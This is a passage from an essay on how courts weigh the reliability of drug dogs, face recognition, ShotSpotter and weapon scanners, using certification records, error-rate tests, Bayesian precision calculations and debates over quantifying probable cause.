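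The decision in *United States v. Retta* (2015) depended partly on the dog's certification records. One document stated that the dog was not properly certified, which an officer blamed on a clerical error. Another organisation had certified the dog, but its certificate omitted the number of vehicles and areas in the test, the number of distractions and the quantity of drugs. Without those details, nobody could compare the test with SWGDOG's guidelines or with the search in the case. A magistrate judge in Nevada found the alert unreliable, and the district judge suppressed the evidence.

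Judge Clark Waddoups of Utah looked hardest at the design of the test. In *United States v. Esteban* (Waddoups, 2017), he criticised a certification programme that avoided double-blind, randomised trials, which he thought put quick certification ahead of scientific rigour. He sympathised with the programme's tight budget but wrote that "the innocent public should not lose constitutional protections" because of it. He did not treat the programme's flaws as sufficient by themselves. The dog had also produced numerous false positives in the field at around that time, and the prosecution's expert could not explain clearly why he counted the dog's behaviour as an alert.

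In *United States v. Acosta* (2019), Duke, an Iowa police dog, had been working for only a month, according to a case note headed *N.D.Iowa*. Two organisations had certified him. The magistrate judge found that the government had not shown one of them to be bona fide but accepted the other, so the presumption applied. It was rebutted because the police department had no policy for evaluating its dogs, could not document which drugs Duke had first learned to detect, kept thin training records with several months missing and no false positives noted, and did not produce the field records it had. The magistrate judge recommended suppression.

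The judges in these cases wanted to know the test conditions and the errors, as an independent evaluator would. None of them required a set pass mark, and a dog with a mediocre but fully documented record might have fared better than some of these dogs did.

### Why "bona fide" has no definition

Kagan did not explain why she left "bona fide" undefined, but there are three likely reasons. The case did not depend on the term, since Aldo's certificate had lapsed and the Court relied on his training. She had no regulator or national standard to cite. A definition would also have needed criteria, and she was reversing the Florida court for imposing a list of criteria.

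As a result, each trial judge has to decide. In *Acosta* the government had to prove that the certifier was bona fide, while in *Diaz* the judge held that the missing failure rates were fatal regardless. The approach in *Diaz* seems better because even an honest, well-established organisation can run an easy test, so its good faith is weak evidence that the dog can do the job.

### Do police want accurate dogs?

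Kagan also trusted certification because police departments have an incentive to use accurate dogs. That incentive can work only if a department notices its dog's mistakes, and Wheetley's incomplete log gave his department no count of fruitless searches.

A department would also have to lose more from a false alert than it gains from a dog that alerts often. A fruitless search takes some of an officer's time, while a successful one can bring an arrest, a conviction and seized property. Doty and Aspray (2021), in *Mythic Infallibility of the Dog's Nose*, name these rewards as reasons for handlers and police forces to let the quality of their information slip. They add that most of the evidence of reliability comes from handlers, police agencies and private certifiers, all of them interested parties. A private certifier's customers are police departments that want their dogs to pass. Handlers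 can also encourage false alerts directly, as in *United States v. Bentley* (2015), where an officer rewarded his dog every time it alerted, whether or not it was right.

Bomb dogs are a useful check on the argument because handlers who might walk past a bomb have a strong reason to want an accurate dog. Yet no team passed in Karpinsky's trial. She and her colleagues attribute this largely to scarce explosives and unrealistic practice, so wanting an accurate dog is not enough to train one. They also note that a bomb-dog team may reasonably prefer extra false alarms to a miss. A drug-dog handler who wants to find drugs may have the same preference, though more false alarms would harm drivers who have no drugs.

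Some evidence also supports Kagan's side. Police have to go to the scene of every alert from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in a Pennsylvania case about a ShotSpotter alert, names several cities that dropped the system, among them San Antonio and Fall River, Massachusetts, where police had compared the alerts with what officers found. So police do abandon a detector that wastes their time, at least when somebody tracks how its alerts turn out. With a dog, officers have usually already stopped the car and are next to it, so a wrong alert wastes less of their time.

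### Face recognition: what NIST measures

No organisation certifies police face recognition the way Drug Beat certified Aldo. The nearest equivalent is a long-running series of tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers send NIST a compiled copy of their software. NIST runs it on its own computers, using millions of photographs the developers have never seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. These tests are far larger and more independent than a typical dog trial. But NIST sets no pass mark, although Virginia, for one, has written a NIST score into its law on police use. And it tests each algorithm on its own, without the police database, the settings or the officer who picks a face from the list.

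The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. With a fixed threshold, the tester chooses one cut-off score and applies it to every search. In one of its main comparisons, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that only three in a thousand searches for people who are not in the database return anyone, then measures how often the algorithm misses people who are in it. Without a fixed threshold, a developer could report few misses without disclosing the false matches that came with them.

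Many American police searches use no threshold and return a candidate list of 20 or 50 faces. Every search for someone who is not in the database then produces a list of innocent people, so the false alarm rate is in effect 100 per cent. NIST reports separately on this kind of use, measuring how often the right person comes first on the list. A lawyer who reads that a system is "99.9 per cent" accurate needs to know whether the figure comes from this ranking test or from a test with a threshold. Neither test measures how often an officer will choose the wrong face from a list that does not include the right one.

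Face recognition software now gives excellent results on good photographs. By 2025 NIST had measured an error rate of about 0.07 per cent for the best algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, searching still photographs of 12 million people. Police stills are often much poorer. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A camera near the ceiling, motion blur, heavy compression or the brim of a cap changes the numbers. This lowers the right person's score, and a stranger may then score higher. Blur also removes details that distinguish one face from another. In NIST results that the Center for Strategic and International Studies summarised in 2020, one leading algorithm had an error rate of 0.1 per cent on mugshots and 9.3 per cent on pictures taken "in the wild". Newer algorithms cope better with poor images, but tests on posed portraits do not measure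 how much better.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people at the same threshold. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found that, in comparisons of one photograph with another, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of a mugshot database, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. Some algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in searches, and the most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest differences. The choice of algorithm therefore matters more than any average for the technology, and NIST now publishes error rates by group for individual algorithms.

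### Britain's tests of police systems

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has tested systems that police forces use, at the settings they use. These tests are closer to certifying a dog with its handler.

In 2023 the laboratory reported on the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. In tests of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, the system recognised 89 per cent of the people on the list who walked past at a threshold of 0.6. The differences between ethnic groups at that threshold were not statistically significant. At lower thresholds the system wrongly matched Black people more often than others. A force that quotes the finding of no significant difference therefore also has to show that it kept the threshold at 0.6 or higher.

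In December 2025 the British government published NPL's tests of a different system, the software that police forces use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. At one of the settings that NPL tested, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women, and a single average for the whole population would not have shown these differences by race and sex.

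The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the change a month later because forces complained of too few leads. At the higher setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in it. The episode shows that a test result applies only to the program at the threshold tested, and that the people who choose the threshold may value leads above accuracy. Kagan's incentive argument did not hold here, because a false match mostly harmed the person matched rather than the police.

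### ShotSpotter's 97 per cent

SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, has said for years that the system is 97 per cent accurate, with a false positive rate below 0.5 per cent. These figures do not come from a controlled test. In 2021 the company, then called ShotSpotter, responded to a critical news article by saying that the 97 per cent figure came from its police customers and that its marketing staff had not produced it (ShotSpotter, 2021).

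ShotSpotter later commissioned an outside check, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), and supplied the data for it. The company gave the auditors the number of alerts it had sent, the possible errors that police customers had reported, its own conclusions about each report, and some sample customer scorecards. The auditors checked that the scorecards agreed with the data and recalculated the percentages. For 2019 to 2021, they calculated an accuracy rate of 97.69 per cent, with gunfire alerts that customers said were wrong making up 0.36 per cent. A follow-up, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), reported 97.63 per cent for 2022.

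The calculation counts four kinds of error:

- an alert for gunfire that did not happen;
- gunfire that the system detected but did not report as gunfire;
- gunfire that it did not detect;
- gunfire that it placed more than 25 metres from the true position.

An alert counts as an error only if somebody at a police department notices the mistake and reports it, and the company then agrees. Every other alert counts as correct. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts, of which fireworks caused 200. Officers reach an empty street each time, cannot tell whether somebody fired a gun and left, and report four errors. The published false positive rate is 0.4 per cent, although 20 per cent of the alerts were wrong. The audit data would look the same if only four alerts had been wrong.

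The ACLU brief compares this to calling a radar gun perfectly accurate unless officers write to the manufacturer to admit stopping drivers who were within the speed limit. It adds that Chicago police reported no false positives among more than 20,000 alerts in the first half of 2021. No acoustic detector in a large city is likely to be that accurate, so the main reason for the zero must be that officers seldom report errors.

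Edgeworth's auditors knew about the under-reporting problem. In one check, they removed the police departments that reported errors least often. In another, they assumed that those departments had reported errors as often as the one at the tenth percentile. Each time, the accuracy rate fell by less than one percentage point. But both checks compare departments with one another. If nearly all departments under-report, so does the one at the tenth percentile, and neither check can detect the under-reporting as a comparison with known gunfire and known fireworks could.

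The 2023 version also contains slips. It defines the small-calibre weapons outside the system's scope as those under 25 millimetres, the size of a light cannon, but the contracts set the limit at .25 calibre, about six millimetres. A footnote gives 276,132 alerts, apparently for 2022, after excluding some customers, which is more than that year's total of 270,367 with those customers included. Neither mistake alters the argument, but both suggest that nobody read the audit very closely.

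The company's 0.5 per cent "false positive rate" is also only the share of alerts that customers complained about. Calculating a false alarm rate in the usual sense would require knowing how many bangs that were not gunfire the microphones picked up, and how many of those led to an alert.

Outside experts have made similar criticisms. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the methods behind the 97 per cent and 0.41 per cent figures published for 2019 and 2020 lack a reasonable level of scientific rigour. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that a developer should validate its method, verify its algorithms and analyse its error rates, and that SoundThinking has largely skipped these steps. The company's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects as untrue the claims that it has never published validation results and that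 the audit is unreliable. But its web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* addresses testing for false alerts by citing the audit's 0.5 per cent, which is a complaint rate and doesn't show whether anyone tested the system.

The company has a fair point that officers who find nothing have not proved that nobody fired, just as finding nothing in the truck did not prove Aldo wrong. The system's true accuracy might be high, but the 97 per cent figure is not evidence for or against that.

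The contracts may also affect how often the system alerts. According to the ACLU brief, they guarantee that it will detect at least 90 per cent of outdoor gunshots from most guns but set no limit on false alerts, which gives reviewers a reason to report doubtful sounds. SoundThinking says it is "absolutely false" that it has no contractual liability for false alerts. A judge would need the relevant city's contract to settle this.

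Courts have nonetheless accepted the figure. In *J.A.R., a Child v. State of Florida* (Levine, 2023), a Florida appeal court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit expert testimony about a ShotSpotter alert. Levine wrote that an external audit had confirmed an error rate of less than half a per cent, but did not discuss how the auditors had counted errors. He also relied on the scientific acceptance of comparing arrival times, a method that dates back to the First World War. That method locates a bang but does not distinguish a gun from a firework. The company's software does that, together with an employee who listens to the recording and decides within a minute. Any proper test would have to include those employees because they make the final decision, as the handler does in a dog trial.

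### Evolv and the sensitivity dial

Evolv makes scanners that check people for weapons as they walk through an entrance. In November 2024 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over allegations that it had misrepresented the effectiveness of some products it sold to schools. According to Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, Evolv admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to change its marketing. It offered 65 school districts the chance to end their contracts early, and five took it. The other 60 may have been content, or may have had nothing ready to replace the scanners.

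The settlement concerned advertising and set no accuracy standard, so it cannot substitute for a certificate. It does show that a vendor's published claims can be bad enough for a regulator to act, and that the action can come after schools have bought the product.

Blad reports that many districts with AI weapon detectors get repeated false alarms from notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the detectors. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told her that schools can turn down the sensitivity to reduce false alarms, but then risk missing guns and knives. A vendor could therefore accurately quote the detection rate at a high setting and the false alarm rate at a low one, although no school could get both at once.

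### When an update outdates the test

A dog's certificate lasts a year because its skill can fade, and SWGDOG expects at least 16 hours of training a month in between. Software doesn't lose skill this way, but a company can replace it overnight. An update may well improve overall accuracy and still make an old test useless, because a new face recognition model spreads its similarity scores differently. A threshold of 0.6 that allowed very few false matches before the update might allow many afterwards. So NPL's 2023 results apply only to the version of the NEC software it tested.

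Matthews and colleagues raise this point about ShotSpotter, noting that nobody has required the company to document repeat tests when parts of its method change. The audit in *J.A.R.* used data from 2019 and 2020, but the alert in the case came in September 2021. It is unclear from Levine's opinion whether the company had changed its software in the meantime, or whether anyone asked.

### Questions for any test report

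1. Did the tester use the same version of the software that produced this flag? The vendor should be able to give the version number and the date of every update since the test. For a dog, the test should have covered the same dog with the same handler, within the past year.

2. Did the tester use the threshold that the police use? If the police search without one, a false match rate measured at a threshold does not apply to them.

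3. Were the conditions like those in the case? A face search that starts from a blurred still needs results on blurred stills, broken down by the groups the suspect belongs to. A sniff around a car needs results from cars.

4. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who supplied the data? An independent tester who only recalculates the vendor's figures has not tested the detector. It is also worth asking whether the vendor could have withheld an unwelcome result.

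5. How many times did the tester try the detector when the target was absent, and how many false alarms followed? A report that gives only a detection rate leaves this out, and small numbers can mislead. If a dog passes 30 blank lockers without a false alert, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

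## Converting error rates into the chance that an alert is right

To calculate a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, a judge needs its detection rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate. For a drug dog, the base rate is the share of sniffed cars that hold drugs. It depends on where and how the police use the detector, so no certificate contains it, and even a good test report is not enough to calculate precision.

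### The formula

Suppose a dog sniffs 10,000 cars, of which one in 100 holds drugs. The dog never misses, and it alerts to 5 per cent of the cars without drugs. (These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples in this section.)

1. One per cent of the cars hold drugs, which makes 100.
2. The dog alerts to all 100.
3. The other 9,900 cars hold no drugs.
4. The dog alerts to 5 per cent of those anyway, which makes 495.
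5. Of the 595 alerts, 100 are right. That is 17 per cent, or about one in six.

The same steps work for any detector:

**precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)**

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It corrects the common mistake of concluding from a 5 per cent false alarm rate that an alert is 95 per cent likely to be right. The 5 per cent is a share of the cars without drugs, and there are so many of those that even a small share outnumbers the cars with drugs.

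If one car in four holds drugs, the same dog alerts correctly to 2,500 cars and wrongly to 375, so 87 per cent of its alerts are right.

The dog and its certificate are the same in both cases, so an alert multiplies the odds by 20 in each (the certified detection rate of 100 per cent divided by the certified false alarm rate of 5 per cent). Odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, and odds of 1 to 3 become 20 to 3. The table shows the result for three hypothetical dogs. The middle one has exactly the scores SWGDOG requires for a pass, on the generous assumption that it does as well at the roadside as in the test.

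| Share of cars that hold drugs | Detects 100%, false alarms 5% | Detects 90%, false alarms 10% | Detects 90%, false alarms 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% right | 8% right | 48% right |
| 5% | 51% | 32% | 83% |
| 10% | 69% | 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 87% | 75% | 97% |

When few cars hold drugs, precision depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Halving the first dog's false alarms would raise its precision in the top row from 17 to 29 per cent, while missing a fifth of the drugs would lower it only from 17 to 14 per cent. The judges in *Keeling* and *Diaz* were therefore right to ask about false alarms and failures.

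### Why prior suspicion matters

An officer's reasons for fetching the dog affect the base rate. If drivers who behave like Clayton Harris carry drugs more often than other drivers, an alert to Harris's truck is more likely to be right than an alert to a car picked at random.

Some sniffs begin with no suspicion. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) describes *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a drug checkpoint where police walked a dog round the cars they stopped. According to the Court's opinion, police stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 55 drug arrests, just under 5 per cent. If that were the base rate, alerts from the first dog in the table would be right about half the time, and alerts from a dog that barely met SWGDOG's standard would be right about a third of the time.

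Goldberg describes a less obvious case, in which a drug dog called Moose was training at a storage facility and alerted to a locker where the police had hidden nothing. Officers then learned that the tenant had earlier drug convictions and sought a warrant based on the alert and the convictions. The convictions raise the odds that the alert was right only to the extent that people with such records are more likely than other tenants to keep drugs in a locker, and the officers would need some basis for saying how much more likely.

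The calculation also assumes that the dog's error rates stay the same when its handler is suspicious. If a suspicious handler cues the dog, raising false alarms from 5 to 25 per cent, precision at a base rate of one in four falls from 87 to 57 per cent.

### The base-rate criticism of Harris

Kagan preferred controlled tests to field records because testers know where the drugs are. Several scholars have objected that this knowledge doesn't help answer the question before the court. Crespo, in *Probable Cause Pluralism* (2020), argues that a judge needs to know the chance that a car holds drugs given that this dog has alerted to it. A controlled test can't supply that because the testers decide how many lockers contain drugs. Crespo cites law professor Andrew Taslitz's example of a dog that is 99.8 per cent accurate, where one vehicle in 10,000 holds drugs. In 10,000 sniffs the dog alerts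 correctly once and wrongly about 20 times, so only about 5 per cent of its alerts are right.

Crespo also argues that the opinion contains an unstated calculation. In a footnote, Kagan accepted that a dog might respond to the odour of drugs that were no longer there, but said this does not matter "in the usual case", because a well-trained dog's alert still establishes a fair probability. Crespo replies that nobody can know this without estimating how often such alerts lead to drugs, a figure the Court declined to require.

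Crespo goes too far in calling a dog's misses irrelevant to the Fourth Amendment. He reasons that the Amendment protects people from searches, and a miss leads to no search. That reasoning works for a judge who can count how many alerts led to drugs, but a judge working from test scores also needs the detection rate to calculate the chance that an alert is right. If the first dog in the table missed half the drugs, its precision at a base rate of 5 per cent would fall from 51 to 34 per cent.

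The Court has a reasonable defence. Officers usually have some reason for choosing a car, and a fair probability may be less than an even chance. If 40 per cent were enough, an alert from the first dog would meet the standard wherever one car in 31 held drugs. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and a judge could well believe that one in 31 drivers showing those signs had drugs in the car. The criticism is strongest when police sniff cars without any suspicion, as *Caballes* lets them. The presumption in *Harris* applies equally in both situations. A defendant may rebut it, but the police know which cars they chose to sniff and what they found, and the defendant usually does not.

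### Searching everyone or checking one suspect

A face search is an extreme case of a low base rate, because at most one person in the database is the man in the photograph. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search compares the photograph with every face on file, so the expected number of wrong matches grows with the size of the database.

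| Faces in the database | Expected wrong matches per search | Share of matches that are right if he is always in the database | Share if he is in it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The last two columns pool the matches from many searches and assume that the software always finds the man when he is there.

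An operator with a larger database can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches. NIST's published rates for searches already account for the size of its test database, but they do not apply to a database ten times as large.

Now suppose that detectives already have a suspect. His car was outside the shop, and in cases like his the suspect is guilty one time in ten. The police compare the photograph with his face alone, using software that recognises the right man 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the software matches 90 of the 100 guilty suspects, and the 900 others together produce about 0.001 wrong matches. A match is then almost certainly right. Even if a poor photograph raised the false-match rate to one in 1,000, the matches would be right 99 per cent of the time. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return about 1,000 wrong people.

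A similarity score that is strong evidence against a man the police already suspected can therefore be weak evidence against a man found by the search. If the search came first, comparing his face again adds nothing, and asking a witness whether his photograph looks like the robber adds little, since the software chose him for that resemblance. Other kinds of evidence can help a great deal. Suppose only one person in 1,000 on file was in town that afternoon, and phone records show that the matched man was. In the search of 100 million faces, that check would reduce the expected wrong matches from 100 to about 0.1.

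These calculations assume that false matches occur at random. In practice, they occur more often with relatives and lookalikes, and with members of groups for whom the software has a higher false-match rate. A large database is also more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the man in the photograph.

### What probability is enough

The Supreme Court had a good opportunity to put a number on probable cause in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), but declined. Police had found cocaine behind the back-seat armrest of a car with three men in it, and arrested all three. Maryland's highest court held that the find was not enough to arrest Pringle, who was riding in the front seat while the car's owner drove, according to the case text in Open Casebook's *Probable Cause*. If only one of the men was guilty, the chance that it was Pringle seemed to be one in three.

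As Crespo recounts, the justices pressed the government's lawyer at oral argument on whether 50, 33, 25 or even 10 per cent would be enough. When the lawyer said that probable cause did not mean "probable", Justice Scalia asked, "Why do we call it probable cause?" The Court upheld the arrest without settling the question, reasoning that the three men might have been acting together. It described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

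Lower-court judges have put percentages on probable cause, but they disagree widely. In a survey of 166 federal judges that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, two put it at 10 per cent, one put it at 90, and the average was about 45, according to Goldberg. In a later survey of 46 federal magistrates by the law professor Ric Simmons, the average was 52 per cent. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Judge Danny Boggs of the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court put it at roughly 5 to 10 per cent. Goldberg also cites *United States v. Donnelly* (2007), in which an appeals court found probable cause although the dog had been wrong nearly half the time.

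The outcome in some of the cases above depends on which threshold is used. An alert with a 17 per cent chance of being right would satisfy Boggs but not the average judge in either survey, while one with an 87 per cent chance would satisfy nearly everyone.

Most scholars believe that the Court has set the standard for probable cause below 50 per cent. Lee (2020) disputes this. She traces the idea to Justice Rehnquist's opinion in *Texas v. Brown* (1983), which never had majority support, and argues that a low standard permits racial disparity in arrests. Crespo agrees that the Court has left the question open. He reads its remarks in *Gates* about the preponderance standard as a refusal to adopt any precise standard. He also points to *Johnson v. United States* (1948), where the Court found no probable cause after officers smelled opium from a hotel room and arrested the woman who opened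 the door, without knowing whether she was alone.

### Should courts set a number?

Max Minzner, a law professor, has called the probable-cause decision "explicitly and exclusively a statement about the probability of a particular outcome". He wanted judges to consider how often an officer's earlier searches had succeeded. Goldberg's proposal of a minimum percentage is narrower, covering cases in which a detector supplies most of the suspicion. She accepts that a vague standard suits an officer weighing a suspect's behaviour. But if one judge requires 40 per cent and another 51, they are applying different legal standards to the same dog.

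Goldberg adds that deference makes the vagueness worse. If a magistrate puts the chance of finding evidence at 35 per cent but accepts that a reasonable officer could put it at 60, it is unclear whether she should issue the warrant. If she does issue it, the reviewing court asks only whether she had a substantial basis for doing so.

Kerr (2011), in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, argues that putting a number on probable cause would make judges less accurate. When police apply for a warrant, the judge sees only their affidavit, a sworn statement of the evidence in favour. It usually leaves out enquiries that came to nothing and always leaves out those the police chose not to make. Kerr imagines police seeking to search one Harvard dormitory room with an affidavit showing that 60 per cent of the rooms contain marijuana. Most people feel uneasy about this, and he thinks they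 are right, because the affidavit doesn't explain why the police chose that room.

Suppose undercover officers had earlier linked half the rooms to drugs, but not this one, and 90 per cent of the linked rooms contain marijuana. If the affidavit is right that 60 per cent of all the rooms do, only 30 per cent of the unlinked rooms do. Kerr fears that a judge who knew that probable cause meant 47 per cent would compare it with the 60 in the affidavit and sign. The number would act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later estimates towards it, and would keep the judge from suspecting that something was missing.

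Kerr also uses a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident, in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and the rest are blue. Many people put the chance that the cab was blue at 80 per cent, but it is 41 per cent. Their mistake is to ignore the base rate, and doing the calculation corrects it, so the puzzle does not prove, as Kerr claims, that numbers mislead. A judge who hears that a dog is "95 per cent reliable" can make the same mistake whether or not the Supreme Court has set a percentage.

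Kerr's argument is strongest against a fixed threshold in warrant applications, where nobody represents the suspect. It is weaker against calculating precision at a suppression hearing, where the defence can ask why the police chose that car and what the handler left out. Andrew Taslitz makes a different objection in *Cybersurveillance Without Restraint*. He argues that standards of proof also guide the police, and that a vaguer standard gives an officer more freedom to decide whom to search.

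*Plausible Cause* (2017) makes a further argument against relying on numbers, which would hold even if judges made no mistakes. It accepts that machines might one day make more accurate decisions than judges, but argues that probable cause also requires officials to explain themselves, so that judges can hold them to values other than accuracy. On this view, even a very precise detector would not be enough if nobody could explain why it had singled out a particular person.

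### Crespo's structured version

Crespo would have judges use statistics for some kinds of evidence and judgement for others. He calls a claim that rests on one fact or very few a "thin script". Examples are a dog's alert, a fingerprint match and a profile that supposedly fits smugglers. He thinks judges should assess these by their success rates. A "narrative mosaic" consists of many facts peculiar to the case, such as the couple's movements in *Gates*, and judges have to weigh it as a whole. When a case mixes the two, he would have the judge assess the statistical part with statistics and the rest by judgement. A face match supported by a witness and a phone record would be a mixed case.

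Under Crespo's scheme, the judge also asks how far to trust whoever makes the claim, and then how much certainty to require. The default would be more likely than not, which judges find easy to apply, with higher or lower standards for special kinds of case. To show why the standard should vary, Crespo uses the example of a power company whose algorithm can tell that half the homes in an area are growing marijuana. Many people would let police search both flats in a two-flat building on that basis, but few would let them search every home in Brooklyn, although each search has the same 50 per cent chance of success. People might accept a search of every home if it were for wiring that could start a fire.

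The type of intrusion matters in the same way for weapon detectors. Suppose a school scanner gives false alarms for 1 per cent of pupils, and one pupil in 50,000 carries a gun. Staff would check about 500 innocent pupils' bags for every gun. A school might accept that many bag checks, but a police force could not defend arresting 500 innocent pupils for every gun.

Where nobody has collected the figures, Crespo would let a judge estimate the probability from related data, give the government a deadline to produce its own, or reject the claim. This is stricter than *Harris*, since the state would bear the burden of having no data. His scheme is limited because police cannot check every claim as easily as they can check a drug dog's alert by searching the car. A man who runs from officers may be a lookout with nothing in his pockets, so finding nothing on him does not prove that the suspicion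 was wrong.

### Using a certificate when nobody knows the base rate

A judge who has both error rates from a certificate can work out how much an alert should raise suspicion, but not whether it makes drugs likely. The judge can, however, calculate how common drugs must be for an alert to be right half the time, which is one car in 21 for the first dog in the table and one in ten for the dog that barely meets SWGDOG's standard. The judge can then ask the officer what made this car at least that likely to hold drugs before the dog arrived. An officer who had stopped a driver like Harris would have an answer, but one walking a dog along a row of parked cars probably would not.

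Even this is unreliable if the test was too small. If the dog that passed 30 blank lockers never misses drugs, and one car in 100 holds them, anywhere from about 9 to 100 per cent of its alerts could be right. ShotSpotter's 0.5 per cent cannot be used in the formula because it is a complaint rate.

A police force could avoid the calculation by recording what its officers found after each alert, as long as it also recorded the searches that found nothing.

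## Reading the field record

A field record shows what share of a dog's alerts led to drugs, a figure that a judge working from a certificate has to calculate. If a handler logs 100 alerts and 40 of the searches find drugs, the precision of those alerts was 40 per cent, and nobody has to guess how many cars in the area hold drugs. Kagan nonetheless thought field records have "relatively limited import", for two reasons.

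A dog's field record can misstate its accuracy in two ways. It leaves out misses, because officers have no reason to search a car that drew no alert. It can also make a correct alert look like a mistake, because the officer may have overlooked drugs that were well hidden or present in tiny amounts, or the dog may have responded to residual odour, the smell that drugs leave behind. Kagan borrowed an example from a police dog manual, in which four skiers smoke marijuana in a car park and then go up the mountain. A dog that alerts to their car five minutes later has performed correctly, although the log would show a fruitless search.

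### Was the dog right, and would a search find anything?

Both objections are good reasons not to judge a dog's nose by its field record, but probable cause depends on what the search is likely to find. At the skiers' car, the dog is right but the search finds no drugs. If police search 100 cars like that one and find drugs in 20, the next search has about a 20 per cent chance of success, even if the dog's nose is perfect.

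Misses matter even less here, because they do not change the share of alerts that lead to finds.

Kagan replied that residual odour does not matter "in the usual case". Crespo objected that this is a claim about frequency, and the obvious way to check it is to record what police found after each alert. The record should include evidence such as the chemicals in Harris's truck, because counting only drugs understates how often searches find evidence of a crime.

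Field records have two other weaknesses, which Kagan did not discuss. They reflect both the dog's accuracy and the officers' choice of cars, so a mediocre dog looks good if its handler fetches it only for drivers who are almost certainly carrying drugs. They also depend on what the handler counts as an error. Lammers, in *Canine Sniffs*, quotes a handler who testified that his dog gave no false positives, only alerts that the police were "unable to verify" at the time, a definition under which no search could count against a dog.

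### Sniffer dogs in New South Wales

A 2001 law in the Australian state of New South Wales allowed police to screen people for drugs with dogs in stations, bars and other public places, and required the state Ombudsman to review its first two years. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) counted 10,211 alerts by 17 dogs. Police found drugs 26 per cent of the time. They searched almost everyone the dogs picked out, so this rate depends little on which alerts officers chose to follow up.

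The share of alerts that led to drugs varied widely by dog and by location. It was 7 per cent for the worst dog and 56 per cent for the best. Police found drugs after 39 per cent of alerts at dance parties and 23 per cent of those in licensed premises. At least 641 people drew more than one alert, and police searched one of them six times.

The police put the dogs' accuracy at about 70 per cent by also counting cases in which officers found nothing but the person admitted some contact with drugs. The NSW Ombudsman saw several problems with this. Some admissions concerned drug use weeks or months earlier, and a few went back more than a year. About a fifth came from people who said they had been near others smoking cannabis, although the police said there was no scientific evidence that dogs respond to that. The most basic problem was that possessing a drug is an offence but smelling of one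 is not. Even if every admission explained an alert, 70 per cent would be an estimate of how often the dogs smelled a drug, and searches would still have found drugs 26 per cent of the time.

Some searches found nothing because officers missed the drugs. One handler described a man whom officers had searched and cleared, although the handler had told them to check the bread roll the man was carrying. The handler then pulled the roll apart and found about ten grams of drugs inside. Such cases support Kagan's point about hidden drugs, though nobody knows how common they are.

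Whether a dog alerts to residual odour also depends partly on its training. One handler told the reviewers that he fed his dog only when police found drugs, to discourage it from alerting to old smells. Another said that the dogs got mixed messages because handlers trained and fed them at home using residual amounts. A police force can therefore try to reduce fruitless searches through training, and use the field record to check whether the training worked.

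Even with a precision of 26 per cent, an alert may have been strong evidence, because the people the dogs sniffed were very unlikely to be carrying drugs. One academic told the Ombudsman that the dogs were hardly better than chance, since about a third of people in their twenties had used drugs in the past year, but few of those people would have had drugs on them at a railway station on a given morning. Police did not record how many people the dogs passed without alerting, though the Ombudsman's observers saw that it was a large number. If one traveller in 100 was carrying drugs, an alert multiplied the odds by about 35, which raised the probability to about one in four.

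The Ombudsman concluded, on the advice of a senior barrister, that an alert alone did not justify even a reasonable suspicion that someone was carrying drugs. New South Wales police now tell officers the same in their instructions, according to Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025), a report by campaigners against both practices. The report uses police figures showing that from 2014 to 2023 officers strip-searched 6,716 people after a dog's alert and found drugs on 40.4 per cent of them. The share rose from 33 per cent in 2018 to 67 per cent in 2023, perhaps because police had become more selective about whom they searched. These figures cover only strip searches, so they are not comparable with the Ombudsman's.

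Redfern Legal Centre treats the other six in ten as cases in which the dog was wrong. That is the mistake Kagan warned against, since the figures cannot show what the dogs smelled. The same data also favour the dogs, because police found drugs three to four times as often in strip searches that followed an alert as in those that did not, where they found drugs about 11 per cent of the time.

### Illinois, then and now

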